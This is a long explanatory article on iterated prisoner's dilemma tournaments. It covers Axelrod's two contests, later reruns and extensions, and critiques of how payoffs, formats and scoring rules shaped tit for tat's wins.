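# What tournaments between strategic programs have shown about cooperation

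## How does a tournament of programs work, and what can it measure?

In a prisoner's dilemma tournament, computer programs play a simple two-player game against one another. In each round, both programs choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine how many points each earns. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the two best-known tournaments around 1980, and the same very short program, tit for tat, won both. Researchers and hobbyists have since held many more, with different rules and entrants, and have drawn lessons from them about cooperation among people, firms, animals and, lately, AI systems. How widely these lessons apply depends partly on the game and partly on the rules of the particular tournament, and it is easy to confuse the two.

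### The game

The game is about thirty years older than the tournaments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the usual credit to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists. In the story, a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers both the same deal. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence on a lesser charge. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other suspect, and confessing counts as defecting.

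Tournaments replace the sentences with points, usually these:

| Your move | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. Any other numbers will do if they meet two conditions.

One condition on the payoffs is T > R > P > S, which creates the dilemma. If the other player cooperates, defecting earns 5 points (T) and cooperating earns 3 (R). If the other player defects, defecting earns 1 (P) and cooperating earns 0 (S). Defecting therefore scores higher whatever the other player does, but two players who both defect get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

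The other condition, 2R > T + S, matters only when the same pair plays repeatedly. It ensures that the two score more by cooperating steadily than by taking turns exploiting each other. With the usual payoffs, each player averages 3 points a round from steady cooperation and 2.5 from taking turns.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, even though both players would do better if they both cooperated. This seems to be why Flood and Dresher cared about the game, since they doubted that equilibria were the natural solutions of games.

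### Playing it again

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players can respond to earlier moves, so a strategy is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. Most of what follows needs only three simple strategies. Two of them, "always cooperate" and "always defect", ignore the history. The third, "tit for tat", cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

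Repeating the game isn't enough to sustain cooperation if both players know when the match will end. In a match of exactly 200 rounds, nothing comes after round 200, so both players treat it as a single-round game and defect. Both can foresee this, so they know that nothing they do in round 199 can change what happens in round 200, and they defect in round 199 too. The same reasoning applies to round 198, and so on back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

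Flood and Dresher's colleagues knew they had a hundred rounds and did not play that way. People seldom do, except in the last few rounds. The argument holds only if each player is certain that the other is rational, certain that the other is equally certain, and so on, and remains so even after a long run of cooperation that rational players should never have produced. A slight suspicion that the opponent might return cooperation can make cooperating worthwhile. Someone who enters a program in a tournament without knowing what the other entrants have written could easily suspect this.

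The calculation changes when players don't know which round will be the last. Suppose that after each round, the same pair plays another with probability w, called the continuation probability. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates can expect R / (1 − w) points over the match. A player who always defects gets T in the first round and P in every later one, for an expected total of T + wP / (1 − w). With the usual payoffs, always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting once w reaches 1/2. A subtler way to exploit tit for tat is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, but this has no advantage over steady cooperation once w reaches 2/3. At or above that value, no strategy does better against tit for tat than steady cooperation, so two players who both use tit for tat are in a Nash equilibrium.

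In 1983 the philosopher Gregory Kavka observed that backward induction works even when the players do not know which round will be the last, as long as both know an upper limit on the number of rounds. A shopkeeper who makes at most one sale a second, and who will not live a thousand years, cannot sell to the same customer a trillion times. If both treat the trillionth sale as the limit, backward induction can start there. The standard model avoids this by keeping w, the probability of another round, constant, so another round is always possible however long a match has gone on.

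Cooperation is only one of many possible equilibria. Always defect is still an equilibrium against itself. The folk theorem, which game theorists had proved well before Axelrod's contests, shows that when the future matters enough, there are equilibria in which the players cooperate together in any fraction of the rounds, from none to all. Players can't use equilibrium analysis to choose which of these to aim for. Axelrod asked people to send in programs so he could see what happened.

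### A tournament small enough to do by hand

Most tournaments are round-robins, in which every program plays every other program and usually a copy of itself, and total points decide the ranking. The table below shows a tournament with three programs and 200 rounds per match. Each row shows the points one program earns in a single match against the program named at the top of each column.

| | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat | Total |
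|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 600 | 0 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Always defect | 1,000 | 200 | 204 | 1,404 |
| Tit for tat | 600 | 199 | 600 | 1,399 |

Each score of 600 comes from 200 rounds of mutual cooperation at 3 points per round. When tit for tat meets always defect, it loses the first round 0 to 5, and both then earn 1 point in each of the remaining 199 rounds, so the final score is 199 to 204.

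Always defect wins by five points, scoring 1,000 of its 1,404 points against always cooperate. If a second copy of tit for tat enters, always defect gains only 204 points and falls from first to last, with 1,608. The original tit for tat gains 600, and both copies finish on 1,999. Always cooperate also gains 600 and finishes on 1,800.

Changing the field, meaning the set of programs entered, was enough to overturn the ranking, even though the three programs, the payoffs and the length of a match stayed the same. If every opponent ignores the history of play, the best reply is to defect throughout. If every opponent starts by cooperating and answers a single defection by defecting for ever, the best reply in a long enough match is to cooperate throughout. No strategy can both defect and cooperate on the first move, so none is best against every field.

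### Letting the field change

An evolutionary tournament makes the field depend on the scores. The organiser runs the contest over many generations, and strategies that score well become more common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) derives the usual rule for a large population whose members meet at random. Let p be the share of the population that uses a strategy, V that strategy's average score, and V̄ the average score of the whole population. The share in the next generation is

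p′ = p × V / V̄

so a strategy that scores 10% above average ends up with a share 10% larger. If shares change only slightly from one generation to the next, the rule comes close to the differential equation dp/dt = p(V − V̄) / V̄, the replicator equation. "Generation" need not mean birth and death, since people who copy whatever seems to be working can produce the same pattern.

In a population that plays only single rounds, the equation gives a bleak result. Cooperators score below average in any mixture with defectors, so their share shrinks in every generation. Repetition can reverse that. Start the three programs from the hand-worked tournament at a third of the population each, use the match scores in the table, and the shares go like this:

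| Generation | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 35.1% | 34.9% |
| 2 | 27.0% | 35.8% | 37.2% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 33.5% | 43.7% |
| 10 | 20.4% | 8.3% | 71.2% |

Always defect leads after one generation, as it did in the round-robin. But it depends on exploiting always cooperate, so its score drops as always cooperate becomes rarer. By the fifteenth generation it makes up less than 1% of the population. A round-robin counts points won against every entrant, including weak ones, whereas an evolutionary run removes the weak entrants and measures how the successful programs do against each other.

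### What the organiser decides

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that a tournament's designer must choose a format, a criterion of success and a population of contestants. They found no justification in Axelrod's writings for his choice of format, criterion or payoffs, and they think other choices would have been as reasonable. The full list of decisions is somewhat longer, and nearly all of them affect the toy tournament's results.

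- Who enters. Organisers have invited experts, taken entries from the public and drawn strategies from a software library. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016), in *An open reproducible framework for the study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, list published tournaments with anything from 13 strategies to 223, and one whose players were blue jays.
- How long a match lasts, and whether the end is fixed or random. With two copies of tit for tat in the field, tit for tat beats always defect only if matches run to at least five rounds. At four rounds it loses, 39 to 40.
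- The payoffs. Lower T from 5 to 4, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma, and tit for tat wins the original three-program contest by 1,399 to 1,203.
- Noise, a small chance that a move comes out, or looks to the other player, as its opposite. After one such slip, two copies of tit for tat trade defections and average 2.5 points a round until another slip interrupts them.
- The scoring rule. Tit for tat can never finish a match ahead of its opponent, because it defects only in reply. Count matches won instead of points, and always defect takes both of the small tournaments. Self-play matters as well: leave it out, and always defect wins even against two copies of tit for tat, by 1,408 to 1,399.
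- How many programs one person may enter. The second tit for tat could have come from the author of the first, who would then have won by adding to the field.
- What entrants can see. They always see the moves so far. They may also know the length of the match, the results of an earlier tournament or, in some contests, the opponent's source code.

### What a ranking measures

A program's rank reflects how many points it scored against the other entrants under that tournament's rules. If any of the programs make random choices, the rank also reflects some luck. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* that the original ranking came from a single run, and that another random seed could have produced a different winner.

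Proofs can cover strategies that nobody has entered. Biologists call a strategy evolutionarily stable if, when nearly everyone uses it, any rare newcomer does worse. Tit for tat fails this test because always cooperate does just as well beside it. In the evolving population described above, once always defect has nearly vanished, tit for tat and always cooperate both earn 600 points from every match, so selection favours neither and always cooperate's share can grow by chance. Once that share passes about half of the population, a few newly arrived defectors will score above average and spread.

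A simulation could show that tit for tat is not evolutionarily stable, but not that the same is true of every strategy. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) states that no strategy in the repeated game is evolutionarily stable, though a great many are neutrally stable, meaning that a single kind of newcomer can match them but not beat them. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* adds that some sequence of newcomers can undermine any Nash equilibrium, much as the spread of always cooperate lets always defect invade. An evolutionary tournament with a fixed list of programs can therefore settle into a state that would not last if new programs could enter.

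The folk theorem allows almost any level of cooperation, but it doesn't predict what a game theorist or a teenage programmer will actually submit. A tournament collects those entries and plays long, complicated programs against each other in combinations that nobody could work through on paper. A single contest in which a crude rule beats sophisticated ones is enough to disprove the claim that sophistication always wins, but establishing a general claim takes much more. In *The Dark Side of the Force*, Arnold (2006) argues that a simulation can explain cooperation in the real world only if it includes every causally relevant factor in the case at hand and its result holds when the inputs vary within their measurement error. Arnold argues that simulations in Axelrod's style fail both requirements. The small tournament above would fail the second, since its three-program version has a different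 winner when T is 4.9.

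## What did Axelrod's two tournaments find?

Axelrod wanted to know how to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma well, and the research of the 1970s was little help. Psychologists had published hundreds of articles on the game, but nearly all their subjects were new to it. Theorists had mostly studied versions with altered rules that removed the dilemma. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) describes the contest he held instead, which was much like a computer chess tournament and was for people who already understood the game.

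### The first tournament

Axelrod's first tournament drew fourteen entries from people in psychology, economics, mathematics, political science and sociology, most of whom had published on game theory. Axelrod added a program that chose between cooperating and defecting with equal probability, and he told the entrants in advance that it would be included. Every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. Under the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation earned each program 3 points a round, or 600 points if it lasted the whole match. Axelrod ran the round-robin five times to get more stable average scores.

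Tit for tat won with an average score of 504 per match. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted it, and it was the shortest program, at four statements. The table gives each program's average and its scores against the programs that came ninth and tenth.

| Place | Submitted by | Average | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anatol Rapoport (tit for tat) | 504.5 | 597 | 597 |
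| 2 | Tideman and Chieruzzi | 500.4 | 310 | 601 |
| 3 | Nydegger | 485.5 | 433 | 158 |
| 4 | Grofman | 481.9 | 376 | 309 |
| 5 | Shubik | 480.7 | 348 | 271 |
| 6 | Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 477.8 | 319 | 200 |
| 7 | Friedman | 473.4 | 307 | 207 |
| 8 | Davis | 471.8 | 307 | 194 |
| 9 | Graaskamp | 400.7 | 588 | 625 |
| 10 | Downing | 390.6 | 555 | 202 |
| 11 | Feld | 327.6 | 274 | 704 |
| 12 | Joss | 304.4 | 244 | 634 |
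| 13 | Tullock | 300.5 | 278 | 193 |
| 14 | Name withheld | 282.2 | 187 | 133 |
| 15 | Random program | 276.3 | 189 | 102 |

The entrants already knew that tit for tat could do well, because Axelrod had sent them a report on a preliminary contest in which it came second. Many of them started from it and tried to improve it, but none of their versions did as well as the original.

Eight of the fifteen programs were nice, meaning that they were never the first to defect (Axelrod disregarded defections in the last couple of rounds), and they took the top eight places. The lowest-scoring nice program averaged 472 points, well above the 401 averaged by the best of the others.

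Nice programs did well partly because there were so many of them. Each scored about 600 points per match in eight of its fifteen matches. The ranking was different against the seven programs that were not nice. In the match scores that Axelrod printed, Downing's program averaged 438 points against those seven, Graaskamp's 430 and tit for tat 397.

Since the nice programs all scored about the same against one another, their order depended on how they did against the rest. Two opponents largely determined that order, though neither did very well itself. Axelrod called them kingmakers, and his critics Amnon Rapoport and colleagues identify them as the entries of James Graaskamp and Leslie Downing. (Amnon Rapoport co-wrote the program that came sixth. He is not the Anatol Rapoport who won.) Ranking the eight nice programs by the sum of the last two columns of the table gives almost their final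 order, except that Nydegger's drops from third to fifth. Tit for tat's victory depended on Graaskamp's program in particular. It finished 61 points ahead of Tideman and Chieruzzi's entry over fifteen matches, and it had scored 287 more than theirs against Graaskamp's program alone.

### How good ideas went wrong

Downing's program, one of the more sophisticated entries, kept running estimates of how often the opponent cooperated after the program had cooperated and after it had defected. It used these estimates to choose whatever would earn the most points in the long run. If the two estimates are about equal, the opponent isn't responding to what the program does, so defecting earns more. If the opponent cooperates much more often after cooperation than after defection, cooperating earns more.

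The flaw in Downing's program was that it started with both estimates at one half, which describes an unresponsive opponent, so it defected in the first two rounds of every match. Tit for tat and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program responded in a way that made the two estimates diverge, and those matches recovered, with each side scoring nearly 600 points. Matches with the other six nice programs deteriorated. Axelrod calculated that if the starting estimates had described a responsive opponent, Downing's program would have averaged 542 points and won easily.

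Johann Joss of Zurich entered a program that plays tit for tat, except that after the opponent cooperates, it defects one time in ten. In one match that Axelrod describes, it and tit for tat both cooperated for five rounds, and then Joss's program defected at random in the sixth. Tit for tat copied that defection in the seventh round, Joss's program copied tit for tat's in the eighth, and they kept taking turns defecting. In round 25, when Joss's program was due to cooperate, it defected at random again. Both programs had now defected in the same round, so each copied the other's defection for the remaining 175 rounds. Joss's program won the match 241 to 236, but two programs that cooperated in every round would have scored 600 each.

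Axelrod thought that many entrants had considered the immediate gain from a defection and the chance that the opponent would punish it. He thought they had overlooked that their own program might then retaliate against the punishment, which would prolong the defections and lower its own score.

At least two other existing programs would have outscored tit for tat. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after its opponent defects twice in a row. Axelrod had sent it out as a sample to show people how to enter, but nobody submitted it. It would have averaged 532 points. The other was Look Ahead, the winner of the preliminary contest, which would have averaged 520. Axelrod concluded that the experts had been too competitive, not forgiving enough and too pessimistic about how their opponents would respond.

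### The second tournament

For the second tournament, Axelrod invited the first entrants back and advertised in journals for users of small computers. He received 62 entries from six countries, submitted by people ranging from professors to a ten-year-old. Some accounts say 63 because they count the random program. All the entrants had a detailed analysis of the first contest, including programs that would have won it, and knew that the others had it too. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports that tit for tat won again. Anyone could submit tit for tat, but only Rapoport did.

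In the second tournament, the players didn't know how long a match would last. Axelrod announced that each round would be the last with probability 0.00346, which gives a median length of 200 rounds. He drew five lengths in advance, and every pair played matches of 63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 rounds. (The passage in the 1980 article lists only four of these, and Knight and colleagues worked out the missing 156 from the reported average.) The average length was 151 rounds, so two players who always cooperated would each average 453 points a match.

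Tit for tat won the second tournament with an average of 434.7 points, followed by Danny Champion's program with 433.9 and Otto Borufsen's with 431.8. Programs cooperated more than in the first tournament, and the average score rose from 2.10 points a round to 2.60. Nice programs still tended to score higher, though the pattern was less consistent. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with one of the bottom fifteen, and the correlation between being nice and scoring well was 0.58.

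The programs that would have won the first tournament did badly in the second. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered tit for two tats, and it came 24th. Two people entered the improved version of Downing's program, which finished 38th and 40th.

Axelrod thinks people drew two different lessons from his report. Some took it as advice to be nice and forgiving. Others expected a field of nice, forgiving programs and tried to exploit them. One program that tried this was Tester, by David Gladstein, which defects in the first round to see how the opponent responds. If the opponent ever defects, Tester makes amends by cooperating and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise, it cooperates in rounds two and three and then defects every other round. Tit for two tats never retaliates against Tester, because Tester never defects twice in a row. Tit for two tats averaged about 227 points a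 match against Tester, while tit for tat averaged 452.

Craig Feathers's Tranquilizer waited longer than Tester to defect. It usually cooperated for the first dozen or two rounds, then tried a defection, and defected more often if the opponent tolerated it. Neither program did especially well overall, because too many opponents retaliated. Tranquilizer came 27th and Tester 46th.

### Five opponents that predicted the ranking

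The full table of results for 63 programs has 3,969 entries. To summarise it, Axelrod used stepwise regression, a statistical method that builds a prediction by adding one variable at a time. He found that a program's scores against just five opponents accounted for 96% of the variation in the tournament scores:

predicted score = 120.0 + 0.202 S₆ + 0.198 S₃₀ + 0.110 S₃₅ + 0.072 S₄₆ + 0.086 S₂₇

Here S₆ is the program's average score against the entry that finished sixth, and so on. The entries in 6th, 30th and 35th place were nice, and the other two were Tester and Tranquilizer. Every nice program scored 453 against each of the three nice opponents, so the formula's predictions for nice programs differ only because of their scores against Tester and Tranquilizer. These two had much the same role as the kingmakers in the first tournament.

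Axelrod used the formula to construct six hypothetical tournaments with different mixes of opponents. In each of the first five, he multiplied the influence of one of the five opponents by five. In the sixth, he multiplied the part of the scores that the formula left unexplained by five. Tit for tat won five of the six and came second in the other, behind a program by Robert Leyland that had finished 49th in the real tournament. This is good evidence that tit for tat's win did not depend on the exact mix of opponents. It is weaker evidence about tournaments with different entries, because all six reweight results from the same entries, whose authors had all received the same report.

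### A thousand generations

Axelrod also turned the second tournament into an evolutionary one, in which all the programs began with equal shares of the population.

The eleven lowest-ranked programs lost half their share within five generations, and by the fiftieth the bottom third of the field had almost disappeared. Paul Harrington's program, which had come eighth, was the only one in the top fifteen that wasn't nice. It was a variant of tit for tat that defected without provocation in round 37, and then more and more often unless the opponent retaliated at once. Its share grew for about 200 generations. By then the programs it exploited were dying out, and by the thousandth generation it had died out as well. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

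Axelrod called this an ecological simulation, not an evolutionary one, because no new strategies could enter.

### Axelrod's explanation and advice

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to four properties: it is nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. Being nice keeps it out of unnecessary conflict. Retaliating at once discourages the opponent from defecting again, and forgiving after a single defection lets cooperation resume. Because the strategy is clear, an opponent can see that cooperating is the best way to deal with it.

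The evidence that clarity helped is the weakest. Axelrod did not measure clarity, and its effect in the second tournament can't be separated from the effect of fame, because every entrant had read about tit for tat and could expect to meet it. He acknowledged that part of its success might have come from programs designed to do well against it.

Axelrod also drew four pieces of advice for people in a long-running prisoner's dilemma, beginning with "don't be envious". In his classes, he had pairs of students play several dozen rounds. He told them to collect as many points as they could, as if each were worth a dollar, without caring whether the other player had more, but they compared scores anyway. Sooner or later one would defect to get ahead, the other would retaliate, and both would end up with less. Tit for tat won both tournaments even though it can't outscore its opponent in any match.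 Axelrod suggests comparing your score with what somebody else could have scored in your place against the same opponent, rather than with the opponent's score.

Axelrod bases his advice not to be the first to defect on the high rankings of the nice programs and on what happened to Harrington's program. He says the advice applies only if the future matters enough, and that defecting right away is better if the players are unlikely to meet again.

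The next piece of advice is to reciprocate both cooperation and defection. Axelrod began the project believing that people should be slow to anger, but changed his mind after seeing opponents such as Tester take advantage of any delay. He was less sure how strongly to retaliate. Tit for two tats would have won the first tournament but came 24th in the second, and nobody had entered programs that differed only slightly in how much they retaliated. He recommended answering each defection with about one defection. Later in the book he added that retaliating slightly less than this would often help to end a cycle of retaliation.

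The last piece of advice is "don't be too clever". Programs like Downing's calculated their moves much as someone decides whether to carry an umbrella, but opponents, unlike the weather, react to what a player does. Other programs used random rules so complicated that they looked unresponsive, which gave opponents no reason to cooperate.

Axelrod contrasts this with chess, where complexity clearly helps. Joss had also entered the simplest program in the Second World Computer Chess Championships, and it came last. Axelrod found that short prisoner's dilemma programs did no better on average than long ones. In the second tournament, tit for tat had five statements, but Borufsen's third-placed program had 77 and Harrington's had 112.

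### How far the work spread

Axelrod suspected that the results mattered for biology and took them to the evolutionary biologist William Hamilton. In a 1981 article in *Science*, which won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the two argued that cooperation based on reciprocity can evolve without foresight. Even a bacterium could play something like tit for tat if it kept meeting the same partner and responded to what that partner had just done.

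In his 1984 book, Axelrod extended the argument to politics and war. He described American senators who exchanged favours and soldiers in First World War trenches who avoided shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. He suggested that his four pieces of advice might help national leaders deal with arms races and military crises. He recognised that this kind of cooperation can also harm outsiders. Rival companies can collude without ever meeting, so he thought antitrust authorities should pay more attention to the conditions that make collusion easy and less to finding secret meetings.

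Axelrod's *Complexity of Cooperation Web Site* says that the book appeared in eight languages, that economists and evolutionary biologists built new theory on it, and that researchers tested its ideas on fish, birds, bats and monkeys. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Robert Axelrod on the evolution of cooperation* (2019) also credits the work with influencing internet governance and cancer research. Rapoport and colleagues found that most researchers and commentators had accepted Axelrod's explanation of tit for tat's success and the policy lessons he drew from it. They quote him as saying, about thirty years after the tournaments, that the rate of citations had not yet peaked.

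Some popular accounts went further than Axelrod did. In its description of *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the publisher says that cooperation "turns out to be our best chance for survival". In the book, Axelrod says that even tit for tat would do poorly if too few opponents returned its first cooperative move.

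## How much of the result came from the tournament's design?

Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments, but they used the same payoffs and format, and he ranked the programs by total points each time. Researchers have since rerun the old programs, added new ones and rescored the old matches under other rules.

### Rerunning the second tournament

The Fortran code for the second tournament's programs survives on a University of Michigan website, but the code that ran the tournament does not. Each program is a function that takes the round number, both players' last moves, their running scores and a random number, and returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. In 2025 Knight and colleagues got these functions working inside a Python library, changing them as little as they could, and ran the whole tournament 25,000 times using Axelrod's five match lengths.

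Tit for tat again had the highest average, 2.878 points a round, almost exactly what it scored in 1980. Otto Borufsen's program, third in 1980, came second with 2.861. Some programs make random choices, so the winner varied from run to run. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, Borufsen's program won 31%, and seven others won the rest. Axelrod's single run therefore had about a 37% chance of producing a different winner.

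A win for Borufsen's long program would have fit poorly with Axelrod's advice not to be too clever. The program mostly plays tit for tat, but it can break out of a run of mutual or alternating defections. Every 25 rounds it also checks how often the opponent has cooperated, and it switches to defecting if the opponent looks random or defects most of the time.

The biggest surprise was Danny Champion's program, which fell from second place to twelfth. It cooperates for ten rounds and plays tit for tat for the next fifteen. After that it forgives most defections, retaliating only some of the time and only against opponents that have cooperated less than 60% of the time. It calculates that percentage from a count of the opponent's cooperative moves, but the surviving code never resets the count, so it can carry over from one match to the next.

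Knight and colleagues corrected this bug before their reruns, so it can't have caused the program's fall to twelfth. It might have helped the program to second place in 1980, but nobody knows whether it affected Axelrod's runs. If he ran each match separately, the error would not have appeared. Luck is unlikely to explain the fall, because the corrected program outscored the new second- or third-placed program in only one of the 25,000 runs. Its average is also about 12 points a match lower than in 1980, while the averages of tit for tat and Borufsen's program have hardly changed. The program that Axelrod ran probably behaved differently from the corrected one.

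The rest of the ranking changed little. Twenty-three of the 63 programs kept their places, and most of the others moved by three places or fewer. Axelrod's five representative opponents still account for 96% of the variation in scores.

In the reruns, programs cooperated in 75% of their moves on average, and only those in roughly the bottom seventh of the ranking cooperated less than half the time. This suited tit for tat, which does well against opponents that will return to cooperating. Knight and colleagues attribute the high rate of cooperation to Axelrod's report on the first tournament, which had led many entrants to write programs that resembled tit for tat or cooperated well with it.

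### Up to four more entrants

A different set of people might have answered Axelrod's advertisements. To see how much that could have mattered, Knight and colleagues took 209 programs from the Python library that had not been in the original field and added them to it one, two, three and four at a time, in every possible combination. This makes nearly 79 million tournaments, but they only had to play each pair of programs against each other 250 times at each match length and then add up the scores for each combination.

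| New entrants | Tournaments | Won by tit for tat | Won by Borufsen's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 209 | 84.7% | 14.8% |
| 2 | 21,736 | 71.7% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 1,499,784 | 60.8% | 36.6% |
| 4 | 77,238,876 | 75.4% | 21.7% |

Knight and colleagues describe the 85% in the top row as an increase on the 63% from the reruns, but the two figures measure different things. In the reruns the field stayed the same and luck decided who won. This test changes the field, and its many repetitions should remove most of the luck. The top row therefore means that adding one entrant stopped tit for tat from winning in 32 cases out of 209. None of the newcomers won. In 31 of the 32 cases the newcomer's presence made Borufsen's program the winner, much as the kingmakers had settled the order in the first tournament. It isn't clear why tit for tat does worse with three newcomers than with four.

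Knight and colleagues think tit for tat kept winning because the other entrants suited it, not because it was strong, and they conclude that "Generalising from that tournament is a mistake." Their test can't establish this by itself, because at least 63 of the programs in every tournament were the originals. It shows only that tit for tat was hard to beat among those programs. Their other runs are better evidence, since tit for tat lost its lead both in a field of 272 programs and when moves sometimes went wrong.

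### The lost first tournament

Nobody can rerun the first tournament with its original code. When Knight asked for it, Axelrod replied, "I don't have the first round." Volunteers have instead rewritten all fifteen programs from the descriptions in Axelrod's article. Knight (2019), in *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament*, played the rewritten programs against one another 500 times. Bernard Grofman's program, originally fourth, came first, and tit for tat came eighth.

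Knight suggests that the rewritten programs may differ from the originals, or that Axelrod's five runs were too few to even out the luck. The first explanation could easily be enough, because tit for tat owed its original win to its score against James Graaskamp's program. Knight gives that program as an example of one that was imprecisely described, and it was the last one the volunteers finished rewriting. If they got it slightly wrong, the order at the top could change completely.

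The same eight nice programs again took the top eight places, with similar scores. Knight also ran an evolutionary version that started from equal shares. All eight survived, and cooperation rose towards 100%. The evidence that nice programs did well in that field is therefore much firmer than the evidence that tit for tat was the best of them.

### A final for the group winners

The tournament's code is lost, but Axelrod had printed the score of every match. Rapoport and colleagues used those scores to work out who would have won if the fifteen programs had been split into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. They tried all 756,756 ways to draw the groups.

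| Program | Reached the final | Won |
|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein and Amnon Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Tit for tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, but once there it won only about a quarter of the time.

The match scores explain why. Everyone knew that matches would last 200 rounds, and the top two programs in this table took advantage of this by defecting in the last two rounds. (Axelrod still counted them as nice.) Each scored 600 points against tit for tat, which scored 595. One of the finals that Rapoport and colleagues describe was between tit for tat, Nydegger's program, and Stein and Amnon Rapoport's program, and each also played a copy of itself. Tit for tat scored 600 against its copy, 600 against Nydegger's program and 595 against Stein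 and Amnon Rapoport's, for a total of 1,795. Nydegger's program scored the same total. Stein and Amnon Rapoport's program scored 596 against its copy and 600 against each of the others, so it won with 1,796.

The winner depends on the format, as Rapoport and colleagues argue, but their percentages rest on tiny differences. In a final between three nice programs, almost the only thing that can separate them is whether they defect in the last two rounds. Programs could not have timed those defections in the second tournament, where nobody knew when a match would end. Changing the format also did not help the programs that weren't nice, since the eight nice ones won 99.7% of the two-stage tournaments.

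Rapoport and colleagues also question the payoffs. They cite experiments from the 1960s in which Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah had people play seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and the rate of cooperation ranged from 27% to 77% depending on the payoffs. The lowest rate came from a version in which a lone defector gained 50 points and the other player lost 50, while mutual cooperation earned each player 1 point. Rapoport and colleagues suspect that tit for tat would lose a tournament with even more extreme payoffs, since one defection could wipe out its gains from a long run of cooperation. They did not run such a tournament, but they cite simulations by Kretz (2011) in which different payoffs produced different winners.

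### Counting matches won

Chess and football leagues are decided by match results, not by pieces captured or goals scored. Rapoport and colleagues therefore ranked Axelrod's programs by the number of matches they won. Tit for tat, which can't outscore any opponent, drops to last place. Johann Joss's program, twelfth on points, comes first, with twelve wins and two draws.

Overall, the two rankings are almost unrelated. Their correlation is −0.10, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order, and with only fifteen programs that is indistinguishable from zero. For a 2004 contest with 223 programs, in which one person could enter many, Rapoport and colleagues found a correlation of −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

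In *Nice Guys Finish Last*, Behr (1981) had already rescored Axelrod's results by which program outscored the other in each match. The programs that did best under this scoring usually cooperated until provoked, but occasionally took advantage of a cooperative opponent.

This criticism of Axelrod is weaker than it looks, because counting wins changes the game. If a win is worth one point and a draw half a point, the two players' results always add up to one, so whatever one gains the other loses. Game theorists call this a zero-sum game. Steady mutual cooperation and steady mutual defection both end in a draw, so neither player has any reason to prefer cooperation, and the dilemma disappears. Most of the difficulty disappears too, because always defect scores at least as much as its opponent in every round and can never lose a match.

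Unlike goals in football, which matter because they decide who wins, the points in a prisoner's dilemma stand for things that people want for themselves, such as profits or a shorter sentence. A prisoner serving ten years is no better off because the other is serving twelve. Behr concludes that a strategy has to suit its objective, which is a more modest claim than the one Rapoport and colleagues make, and easier to accept.

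Rapoport and colleagues are more convincing when they point out that a program's place in Axelrod's own ranking depends partly on matches between other programs, which shouldn't matter to someone who only wants to do well in their own dealings. A similar problem arises whenever a tournament rewards people for their rank, even if it ranks them by points. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld imagines a game in which players can sometimes secretly make an opponent lose 100 points, without gaining or losing any themselves. Wanting to finish first always gives players a reason to do this, which they wouldn't have if they cared only about their own points.

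With two entrants, a prize for finishing first makes the contest completely zero-sum. In a larger field, most opponents aren't close rivals, so a program gains less from hurting them, although two favourites that recognised each other would still have a reason to hurt each other. Oesterheld guesses that the problem is small in ordinary prisoner's dilemma tournaments, where a program has to give up many of its own points to hurt an opponent.

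Axelrod's second tournament supports his argument. Tit for tat finished about 50 points ahead of Champion's program over 63 matches. If Champion's program had defected throughout its match with tit for tat, tit for tat would have lost about 300 points, but Champion's program would have lost about 300 too.

Paying entrants in proportion to their points would remove the incentive to harm opponents, but people would get money just for entering, and charging an entry fee to prevent this might bring the contest under gambling law. Oesterheld suggests splitting the entrants into two groups. Each program plays only against the other group and is ranked only within its own, so it gains nothing by harming an opponent. But each program then meets about half as many opponents, so its score is a less reliable measure of how good it is.

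### When everyone knows the last round

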